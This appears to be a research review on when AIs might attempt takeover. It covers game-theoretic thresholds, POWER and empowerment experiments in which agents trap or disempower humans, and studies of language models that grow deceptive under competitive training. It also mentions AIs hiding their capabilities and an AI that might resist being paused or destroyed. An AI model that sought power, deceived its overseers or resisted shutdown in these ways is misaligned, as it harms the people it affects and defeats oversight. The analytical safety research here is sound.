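In practice, developers wouldn't know λ. Suppose that competitive training made 10% of AIs hostile and left the rest indifferent, and that all of them had k = 5. If each had a 50% chance of success, none would attempt a takeover. At 70% only the hostile AIs would, and at 95% they all would. Keeping the chance of success low would therefore protect people even if developers couldn't tell which AIs were hostile, but developers might not know p either. Mohseni shows that both aligned and misaligned AIs could have reason to hide their abilities if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable.

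The example also has only one AI. Carlsmith points out that an AI that needs allies with different goals will probably have to share the gains with them. Suppose our AI must promise half the resources to an ally, so that success gives it only 5 units. With no aversion, the indifferent AI's threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.80, because success is now only 1 unit better than peace. The hostile AI's threshold rises only from 0.33 to 0.46, because sharing the resources doesn't reduce its satisfaction at humans' defeat. Hostility could therefore matter more when AIs have to cooperate to take over, provided they are hostile to humans and not to each other.

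Competition between AIs for resources could also change which attitudes are common. In part of Mohseni's model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned variants leave 20% of resources to humans, misaligned variants that leave nothing will spread unless their expected loss from sanctions is at least 20%. With a 50% chance of detection and a 30% penalty, the expected loss is 15%, so the misaligned variants take over. This selection favours indifference over care, but it would not favour spite, because a variant that spent resources on harming humans would keep less than an indifferent one and spread more slowly.

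The example fixes the peaceful deal, but people might offer a powerful AI better terms. At p = 0.9 and k = 0, an indifferent AI expects 9 units from an attempt and humans expect 0.8, so both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave the AI between 9 and 9.2 units. A hostile AI would demand at least 9.1. Such a deal might be hard to reach or keep. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that people and AIs could easily disagree about who would win a war, and that a deal is hard to trust when one side's power is growing. He limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, because strategic models have little application when one side is vastly stronger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers how AIs might make more credible commitments, such as by using tools that let others verify them. Such tools could make peace more stable.

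Finally, an AI's goals may not be a sum of payoffs. Suppose an AI cares only about having more than humans do. The original deal gives it 4 units and humans 6, so it has already lost and risks nothing by attempting a takeover. If it had no aversion to seizing power, it would try at any chance of success. But if the deal gave it 6 units and humans 4, it would already have what it wanted and no reason to attempt a takeover.

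## How opposed goals change the value of power in formal models

In the takeover example, the AI and humans divided a fixed stock of resources, so they were in conflict even when the AI was indifferent to people. Whether that is realistic depends on how much one side's power comes at the other's expense. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, captures how well an optimal agent could do across many possible goals. Researchers have extended it to situations with several agents, proving a theorem about players with directly opposed goals and running experiments on agents whose goals are identical or unrelated.

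### POWER with several players

An agent's power depends partly on what other agents do. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) gives the example of a team project. A member can get almost any result she wants if her teammates follow her every request, but very little if they sabotage her work. Most teams are in between, because their members' goals partly agree.

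In their model, each player i has a goal, called its type tᵢ, and all the players act at the same time. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given one's type. If σ is the list of everyone's strategies, player i's POWER is

POWERᵢ(σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here fᵢ is the reward player i expects from action aᵢ when the others follow their strategies, σ₋ᵢ. The maximum is over the actions available to player i, and E is the average over its possible goals. A player's POWER is the average reward it could get by responding perfectly to the others, whatever it actually does.

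The theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The proof compares what each player could get with what it does get:

- A player's best action gives it at least as much as its actual strategy, so its POWER is at least its expected reward.
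- Total POWER is therefore at least the total expected reward, which is c.
- The two totals are equal only if every player is already making its best response for each of its possible goals. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in such a game.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so c is 0. If both show heads, the matcher has a POWER of 1 because it is already winning. The other player also has a POWER of 1 because it could have won by showing tails, so the sum is 2. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Neither can then expect to do better than break even, so the sum is 0.

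More generally, if the matcher shows heads with probability p and the other player does so with probability q, the matcher's POWER is |2q − 1| and the other player's is |2p − 1|. A player can reduce its opponent's POWER by becoming harder to exploit, but it can't increase its own POWER by playing better.

Changing the players' goals doesn't change these formulas. Suppose both players want the coins to match, so each gets 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Their POWER is still |2q − 1| and |2p − 1|, but now they can both show heads indefinitely and keep a total POWER of 2, because neither would gain by switching. When their goals are opposed, they can't sustain that total because the loser has a reason to switch.

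Unrelated goals fall between identical and opposed ones. Suppose each player is equally likely to want a match or a mismatch, whatever the other wants, and each can see the other's goal. Half the time they want the same thing and can have a total POWER of 2. The other half they are playing matching pennies, and the total at equilibrium is 0. The average is 1, so in this game going from unrelated to opposed goals removes as much POWER as going from identical to unrelated ones.

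### Is the theorem obvious?

The researcher Adam Shimi commented on Stavrianos and Turner's post that he thought the result was obvious, since a player who plays better in a constant-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that instrumental convergence had also seemed obvious before anyone proved results about it. He was glad to reach the expected conclusion with the same notion of POWER that the single-agent theorems use. Turner had also guessed at first that total POWER would be constant however the players behaved, which is false when both players in matching pennies show heads. After working out why, Shimi was somewhat more positive.

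Another commenter found it odd that total POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly. The total can be misleading as a measure of how well the players are doing. When both players show heads, the total includes the matcher's win and the win the other player could have had by switching, though only one of these can happen.

The more serious limitation for the question of AI risk is that a constant-sum game assumes opposed goals. The theorem shows that one capable opponent can gain POWER only if another loses it, but it does not show that an AI with an unrelated goal would be an opponent.

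Stavrianos and Turner suspected that POWER gradually becomes scarcer as players' goals move from identical to opposed. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), tried to measure where a game falls between the two. Its score is the highest total payoff the players can reach together, minus the sum of each player's highest possible payoff. Matching pennies scores 0 − 2 = −2, and the version in which both players want a match scores 2 − 2 = 0.

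The measure has trouble with games that mix cooperation and competition. In the post's prisoner's dilemma, two players can get a total of 4 by cooperating, but either could get 3 by betraying a partner who cooperates. The game scores 4 − (3 + 3) = −2, the same as matching pennies, even though its players can gain by working together. The post attributes the matching scores to its arbitrary choice of payoffs and leaves open how the measure relates to the scarcity of POWER.

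### A human and an AI on a grid

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022), the last of three linked posts, reports experiments on two agents with unrelated goals, one representing a human and the other an AI. The agents move from cell to cell in simple simulated worlds called gridworlds. A state is the pair of the agents' positions, so a 3-by-3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 states. Each agent's goal assigns every state a random reward between 0 and 1.

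The experiments have six steps:

1. The researchers choose a goal for the human and a goal for the AI.
2. The human learns the best way to pursue its goal while the AI moves at random, as if it were part of nature.
3. The researchers freeze the human's behaviour.
4. The AI learns the best way to pursue its own goal, given how the frozen human behaves.
5. For every starting state, the researchers calculate how much future reward each agent can expect.
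6. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and take the average, which is each agent's POWER in that state.

This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed by comparison. It also changes what the human's POWER means. Stavrianos and Turner's definition assumes a player responds perfectly to the others, but the human on the grid keeps behaving in a way that suited a world without a capable AI.

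Harris and Suo then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states. The correlation is positive if states that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, and negative if they tend to be bad for the other.

When the agents had identical goals on the 3-by-3 grid, the correlation was necessarily 1, because both agents received the same reward at every step. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal.

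When the goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5. The human had the most POWER when it was in the centre, within two steps of every cell, and the AI was in a corner. The human had less when the AI was in a position with more options. This happened even though the agents could share a cell, and so couldn't obstruct each other, and the AI's goals didn't generally favour the human doing badly. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

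### What the negative correlation measures

The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, probably because the AI could exploit the human's predictable behaviour from almost anywhere. The correlation of −0.5 therefore mainly reflects the human's losses when the AI was well placed, rather than each agent gaining when the other lost.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Let x be the quality of the human's position and y the quality of the AI's, scaled so that each has a variance of 1 and uncorrelated across states. Suppose that the AI's POWER is y and the human's is x − dy, where d is the harm a good position for the AI does to the human. The correlation between them is then

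−d/√(1 + d²)

The correlation is −0.5, the same as in the experiment, when d is about 0.58, even though the AI in this model gains nothing from the human being in a bad position.

This distinction matters when comparing competitive and cooperative training because an AI whose POWER doesn't depend on the human's position has no general reason to worsen that position. It does harm by improving its own. An AI that wanted the human to lose would have a reason to improve its own position and also to worsen the human's.

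The design of the experiments also builds in some of the conflict. Each reward belongs to a pair of positions, so whenever the AI moves, it changes which rewards the human can reach. Many unrelated goals in real life are less entangled. A stamp collector and a coin collector, for example, rarely get in each other's way. The human in the experiments also can't learn how the AI behaves, so some of its loss may come from following habits that no longer work.

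To find out how similar the agents' goals had to be to avoid a negative correlation between their POWER, the researchers gave them identical goals with probability β and unrelated goals otherwise. This makes β the correlation between the agents' rewards. Each agent's POWER in a state is β times its POWER with identical goals plus (1 − β) times its POWER with unrelated goals. As β rose from 0 to 1, the correlation between the agents' POWER rose from about −0.5 to 1, crossing zero at a β of about 0.2.

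When β is 0.2, there is an 80% chance that the AI's goal has nothing to do with the human's, so the threshold does not mean that an AI needs to share only a fifth of people's values. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold depends on this way of mixing goals. An AI with a single goal that partly matched the human's might behave quite differently. The researchers also warn that two goals can be highly correlated overall even if the state the AI likes best, which a capable AI would head for, is one the human likes least.

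A positive correlation between goals doesn't rule out conflict either. Two friends building in Minecraft may benefit from each other's work, but only one can mine a particular block of gold. Even two builders who want exactly the same house might each try to protect themselves, because neither is sure the other would finish it properly. The experiments can't represent this mistrust, because the AI knows how the human will behave and the human ignores the AI.

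### Blocking the human's way

Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells. They compared short-sighted agents, for which each extra step to a reward cuts its value to a tenth (a discount rate of 0.1), with far-sighted agents, for which each extra step cuts it to 99%. They also tested a rule that stopped the agents from sharing a cell, so one could block the other's path.

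| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The figures are correlations between the two agents' POWER. Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, because both lost options when they stood next to each other. For example, without blocking, when the agents could share a cell, the human had more POWER with the AI beside it in a corridor (0.680) than with the AI at a junction (0.653), where the AI had more options. With blocking, the human had less POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.640) than with the AI at the junction (0.651).

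When the agents were far-sighted, the AI's ability to block the human made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI could trap the human there by standing at the entrance. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. The human's POWER was unusually low in those states. This advantage for the AI appeared fairly suddenly as the discount rate rose above 0.9.

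An AI with an unrelated goal can therefore benefit from being able to confine a human, even if it doesn't want the human to lose. A likely reason is that the AI's rewards depend on both positions, and a trapped human is easier to plan around. But to keep the human trapped, the AI has to stay at the mouth of the corridor, which limits its own movement. Having the option to block raises the AI's POWER, but for many of its goals it would do better not to use that option. A hostile AI would have an extra reason to accept the loss of movement, though the experiments did not include such an AI.

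Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs, based on a small selection of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They also note that real rewards are sparser than the evenly spread ones on their grids. Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, released the software as a toolkit called POWERplay. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites it as a way to measure power-seeking incentives among several agents, but calls it an open question whether trained frontier systems internally treat shutdown as undesirable.

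### A helper that harms a bystander

More recent experiments have used a related measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions influence the states that follow. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one person while a bystander pursued separate goals nearby. The assistants moved boxes around a 5-by-5 grid. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

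The experiment covered four levels of ability, with 100 layouts each, and two types of assistant. One tried to increase the user's empowerment, and the other worked out where the user was going and helped them get there. The share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment ranged from 27% to 96%.

The most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, had both the lowest and the highest rates of disempowerment. It disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts when it tried to increase the user's empowerment, but in 96% when it helped the user reach a particular place. Yang and colleagues suggest that in the second case it treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The least capable assistant, which could only push adjacent boxes, disempowered the bystander in 43% and 49% of layouts, respectively, and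 the difference was not statistically significant.

None of these assistants was hostile to the bystander, so the results support the view that cooperative training can also put an AI in conflict with people. But the choice of goal mattered most for the most capable assistant, so the results do not support the stronger view that goals stop mattering once an AI is capable enough.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant for the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell considerably, so an assistant that takes everyone's interests into account may be less useful to its user.

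### How much opposed goals could add

Harris and Suo did not test opposed goals, but their definitions determine what the correlation would be. If the AI's reward in every state is 1 minus the human's, their rewards add up to 1 at every step. POWER is an average of future rewards, so the two agents' POWER also adds up to 1 in every state, and the correlation is −1 whenever POWER varies. This would be true whether the human lost a great deal or almost nothing, so the fall from −0.5 to −1 doesn't measure how much harm hostility adds.

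It is more informative to compare how much an AI would gain by taking control. Suppose that whoever is in control picks one of n outcomes, and that the human's reward for each is drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. As in the shutdown example, the best of the n outcomes has an expected reward of n/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the worst has an expected reward of 1/(n + 1). An AI may have the same rewards as the human, unrelated rewards with the same distribution, or opposed rewards (1 minus the human's). With nine outcomes, the expected rewards are:

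| AI's goal | AI's reward if the human chooses | AI's reward if the AI chooses | AI's gain from control | Human's reward if the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unrelated | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Opposed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The AI with opposed goals gains twice as much from control as the one with unrelated goals, and the human loses twice as much to it. This holds for any n above 1, because the AI gains (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)) with unrelated goals and (n − 1)/(n + 1) with opposed ones. If taking control carries no penalty, both AIs will take it. With n = 9, if the penalty is between 0.4 and 0.8, only the AI with opposed goals will, much as in the takeover example.

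The doubling depends on a randomly chosen outcome being fairly good for people. If only one outcome in 100 was worth 1 to them and the rest were worth 0, an AI with unrelated goals would leave them with 0.01 on average, and an AI with opposed goals would leave them with 0. Opposed goals would then be barely worse than unrelated ones, unless the AI could find outcomes worse for people than losing everything. The example also makes the AI's goals opposed to the human's in every respect, whereas an AI trained to win at something might want people to lose only at that.

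The closest thing to an experiment with opposed goals comes from video game design. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) built a computer-controlled character that acted to increase its own empowerment and reduce the player's. When the two aims had equal weight and the character could shoot, it stayed in its own part of the level and killed the player only if the player came in. When they gave much more weight to reducing the player's empowerment, the character left the safer area and hunted the player down.

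In another test, the character could push and heal the player. It pushed the player into lava, then healed the player enough to prevent death but not enough to allow an escape. Keeping the player alive added to the character's own empowerment because it could control a living player. When the researchers reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment, it let the player die. An interest in power can therefore keep a hostile agent from risking itself or destroying its victim, though the victim may not be better off. The study only describes how the character behaved, and every version it reports was hostile to some degree, so it offers no comparison with an indifferent character.

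In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) define one cooperating agent's power over another as how much it could reduce the other's reward by acting against it for a single step. In one of their games, a player can choose a risky action worth 3 or a safe one worth 2. A hostile partner could reduce the value of the risky action to 0 but couldn't affect the safe one, so the partner's power is 3 if the player chooses the risky action and 0 if the player chooses the safe one.

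If a player subtracts λ times its partner's power from its reward, the risky action is worth 3 − 3λ and the safe one is still worth 2. The player chooses the safe action when λ exceeds 1/3. Li and Dennis used this method to train agents in a simulated kitchen to give up some reward for less exposure to each other. The approach is useful when developers don't know what goals their training has produced, because it limits what a hostile partner could do without anyone having to identify that partner first.

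*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes the opposite of a hostile AI, one whose objective is to increase human power and share it fairly. The paper finds many of the resulting incentives desirable, but warns that the AI might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, and that the gap between its power and that of individual humans might grow. So even an AI that valued people's power could have instrumental reasons to resist them.

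All these models begin with agents that already have particular goals. Turner later added a note to his copy of the post he wrote with Stavrianos, warning readers not to equate rewards with goals. An AI that receives zero-sum rewards in training may not become the kind of opponent the constant-sum theorem describes.

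## What happens to language models trained to win

Researchers can test whether training a language model to win changes how it behaves in the contest, and whether that change carries over to situations where there is nothing to win. So far they have more evidence on the first question.

### Competing for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou ran their contests for approval with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models had to base each sales pitch, campaign message or social media post on a real document, such as an Amazon description of an electronic product or a news article. The researchers used 1,024 documents per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

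OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the 20 members of the audience, who had different life stories and commented on each pair of messages before choosing one. Training on the winning message alone is called rejection fine-tuning. It minimises the loss

L_RFT = −E[log π(m_y | a)]

Here a is the document, m_y is the winning message with the reasoning that led to it, and π(m_y | a) is the probability that the model would write them. E is the average over the training examples. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments:

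L_TFB = L_RFT − λE[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

The sum is over the comments tᵢ of all 20 people, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight on predicting comments. A model trained this way learns both which message the audience chose and what they liked.

Training usually made the models more persuasive. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 56.3% of the time, though Qwen's won only 50.1%. Real people also preferred pitches by Llama trained with text feedback, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), a margin that would rarely arise by chance.

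El and Zou had GPT-4o check the test messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind, followed by the relative change from the untrained model.

| Problem | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
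| Populism (elections) | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |

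The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model invented a silicone watch case. In a post about a bombing, another changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

Some of the large relative increases involve very few messages. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation is a change from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. With text feedback, its disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to dismiss as chance. The researchers ran the GPT-4o check three times and reported how much the results varied, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

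Under both training methods, Llama's social media posts became more popular but contained disinformation less often, so seeking approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. Llama's posts still contained disinformation more often than those of the trained Qwen models (5.53% with text feedback, compared with Qwen's 4.79%). The choice of model affected the disinformation rate more than training to win did.

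Some of the abstract's headline pairs combine results from different models or training methods, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, while the deception figure comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with rises in disinformation and populism from Qwen, which gained only 2.4%. The social media figures all come from one model, Qwen with text feedback. The gains are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests, not forecasts of extra sales or votes.

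El and Zou's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, keeps these headline figures. A revised version of the paper adds the test with real people and another simulated audience, described by characteristics such as age, education and income instead of life stories. With this audience, the increase in populism held up best, appearing in all four trained models and averaging 19.3%. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0% on average, but for three of the four models the rise was smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the GPT-4o check. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Disinformation on social media rose by 9.2% on average, because a 77.4% increase in one model outweighed decreases in the other three.

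### Was rivalry the cause?

The simulated people in these contests were judges, not opponents, so the experiment does not test what happens when an AI trains to defeat humans. The judges saw only the two messages, not the product description or news article behind them, so an invented silicone case could make a pitch more attractive with no risk of exposure. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and penalise fabrication. The dishonesty could therefore come from rewarding a model through judges who can't check its claims, even without a rival. If people rated one pitch at a time, and a developer trained the model on the highly rated ones, the model would still be rewarded for inventing attractive details. Developers use human feedback to train helpful assistants in much the same way, so those assistants could develop the same weakness if people preferred confident answers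 and couldn't tell which were true.

A cooperative control group would help separate these explanations. The researchers could have trained the same models on the same products, but rewarded pitches that led customers to choose a product that suited them. They could also have trained a neutral group on a randomly chosen message from each pair, to see what further training does without selection for winning. These controls matter because, in the sales task, rejection fine-tuning barely improved Qwen's chance of winning, yet its measured misrepresentation rose by more than half. If that rise was real, it is hard to attribute it to greater competitive success.

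Other work suggests that the link between deception and winning depends on the contest. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied language-model agents that bid against each other. Before the agents had adapted to the contest, a group of high-performing models won 80% of the time when their instructions did not mention deception. When the instructions allowed deception, their deception-density score rose from 0.36 to 0.62, but their win rate fell to 66%. Training against an opponent can also reduce deception. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) achieved this by training agents against a monitor rewarded for exposing deception.

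The harm in *Moloch's Bargain* is mostly dishonesty and divisive rhetoric rather than power-seeking. The GPT-4o evaluations did not test whether the trained models would resist shutdown, acquire resources or try to control people. Learning to mislead an audience could help a model succeed if it later tried to dominate people, but it would not show that the model was more likely to try.

### Self-play to improve reasoning

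Games against opponents are a more direct form of rivalry. An early example involving language is Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. Cicero reached human-level play by combining a language model with a separate algorithm that planned its strategy. Because the planning was separate, Cicero's success is weak evidence about what goals a language model would develop if training rewarded it for winning.

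More recent projects train the language model itself on games, mostly to improve its reasoning on other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, a single model plays both sides of each game and writes out its reasoning before each move. Training makes the winner's moves and reasoning more likely and the loser's less likely. The model keeps winning about half its games because its opponent improves with it.

One side may have an advantage, so the researchers compare each result with what the model usually achieves in that role. If R is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and b is the running average for the role, the training signal is

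A = R − b

After each game, the average b becomes αb + (1 − α)R, where R is the game's reward and α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. If the player who moves first wins 60% of games and loses 40%, b settles around 0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second. A win, worth 1, then produces a signal of 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, because winning from the weaker position is harder. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its performance on other tasks fell.

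The training improved general reasoning. One small Qwen model's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7. Some habits carried over to mathematics better than others. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, but it calculated expected values in 78% of games and only 28% of solutions.

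The model also improved at a game called Truth and Deception, which it had not trained on. Its win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. A version trained only on noughts and crosses, which has no hidden information to lie about, won 79.9% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from better reasoning or from learning how to play text games, rather than from learning to lie. The result also does not show how often the model would lie outside a game.

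*GameSmith* reports that a small model gained 17.0 points on reasoning tests from imitating a larger model's play, and only 2.4 more from competing in self-play afterwards. Developers who want better reasoning might get most of the gain without self-play, though a model that imitates a competitor could still pick up the competitor's habits.

The main evaluations in *SPIRAL*, *MARSHAL* and *GameSmith* measure game results and correct answers. They do not measure whether the trained models are less honest with users or more willing to harm an opponent when harm brings no advantage.

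### Competitive and cooperative training compared

*MARSHAL* comes closer to a direct comparison because it trained versions of the same model, Qwen3-4B, on different games. Two versions each learned one competitive game, either noughts and crosses or Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker. A third learned a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints and share a point for every card they play correctly. A fourth learned all three games.

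The researchers then used each version in two systems where several copies of a model answer questions together. The copies debate in one system and work as a team in the other. The figures are average percentages of correct answers across seven tests.

| Training | Debate | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| No game training | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Noughts and crosses | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.54 | 81.54 |
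| Hanabi | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Among the versions trained on a single game, those trained on competitive games did best in debate, but the poker version scored the same as the Hanabi version in teamwork. By this measure, training to win at poker evidently did not make the model a worse teammate. The noughts and crosses version also improved at Hanabi, scoring 50.5 compared with 55.6 for the version trained on Hanabi.

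The type of training opponent affected how well such skills carried over. When the researchers trained the noughts and crosses specialist against a fixed expert instead of a copy of itself, it became better at noughts and crosses but scored only 34.9 at Hanabi. A poker specialist trained against a fixed expert scored zero in every game except poker.

Models showed hints of carrying their roles from games into other work. In a debate, the noughts and crosses specialist recognised that it was on the negative side and looked for an alternative answer that would convince the judge. The debate system had assigned it that side, so arguing for it isn't a sign of hostility. *MARSHAL* also reports an 11.5% reduction in "inter-agent misalignment" in the version trained on all three games, but this term covers failures such as ignoring another agent or drifting off the task, not harmful goals.

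The comparison has two weaknesses. Poker and Hanabi differ in many ways besides whether the players compete, including their rules, hidden information and length. Also, a model can answer correctly whether it is honest, selfish or spiteful, so the teamwork scores don't measure what it would do if its interests conflicted with its partner's.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, instructed the same model to pursue different objectives in the same games. Copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other, and each copy could read its opponent's previous program before revising its own. Some copies had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

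Agents whose instructions permitted deception made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints. Yet they did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Instructions are a poor substitute for training, though, because a developer can remove an instruction and get the original model back, whereas training might leave a tendency that persists after the contest.

A closer test would train copies of one model on the same task and change only the reward. In a negotiation, for example, one copy could earn points for getting more than its partner, another for the total value of the deal, and a third for its own share. Researchers could then test all three on unrelated tasks, including whether they would lie to a user, accept a loss to harm a rival, or resist correction. Differences between them would be much easier to attribute to competition than the results in *Moloch's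 Bargain* or *MARSHAL*.

### Differences between commercial models

Commercial models already differ greatly in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models scored similarly on an index of competitiveness, between 0.28 and 0.38, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

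Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a player always earns more by betraying the other player (defecting), but players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating.

The pattern suggests that developers' training choices affect cooperation more than they affect strategic skill. Affonso proposes that models learn similar strategic reasoning from similar text, while later training makes some more cooperative than others. The four most capable Anthropic models each cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Across a series of OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

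Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so the models' behaviour in it gives a clue to why they cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of ten, then never in the tenth, as one would expect if it cooperated only to raise its score. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. It may value cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso notes that it may not have applied the usual reasoning about final rounds.

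We can compare the models less precisely than the headline range implies. GPT-5 Nano played against other language models as well as fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy.

The choice of opponents matters a great deal for a model that reciprocates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a defection. If its opponents cooperate in a fraction f of rounds, its own rate should be roughly

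4.5% + 88.3% × f

That rate is about 71% against opponents that cooperate three quarters of the time, but only 22% against opponents that cooperate a fifth of the time. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time after cooperation and 1.0% after defection, so its rate would stay very low against any opponent. The two models do behave differently, but mainly with a cooperative partner.

None of this shows that competitive training is the cause. The models differ in size, data and many stages of training, and the study did not vary any of these while holding the others fixed. Affonso accepts that observational data can't identify the mechanism. A low rate of cooperation isn't evidence of hostility either, because a model could defect only to raise its own score, not to make its opponent lose.

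### How narrow training can spread

If competition teaches a model to mislead customers, the greater worry is that it might also behave badly in other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

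*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that training on one subject causes in others. Both the prompts and the harmful content must be outside the training subject, and the change must be more than a loss of ability. *Moloch's Bargain* uses the term in its subtitle, but its results don't meet this definition because El and Zou tested sales models on new products and election models on new candidates, so the misconduct stayed within the tasks the models were trained on.

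The training data also differ. Betley and colleagues chose harmful examples, while most winning messages in a contest may be harmless. If the winning pitches misrepresented products about as often as Qwen's later did, around 99 in 100 of the examples it learned from contained no misrepresentation. The insecure code experiment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that a small amount of dishonesty in a contest would be enough to cause them.

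In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) later reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the intended task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. In a separate test with medical training data, early stopping prevented the spread of untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

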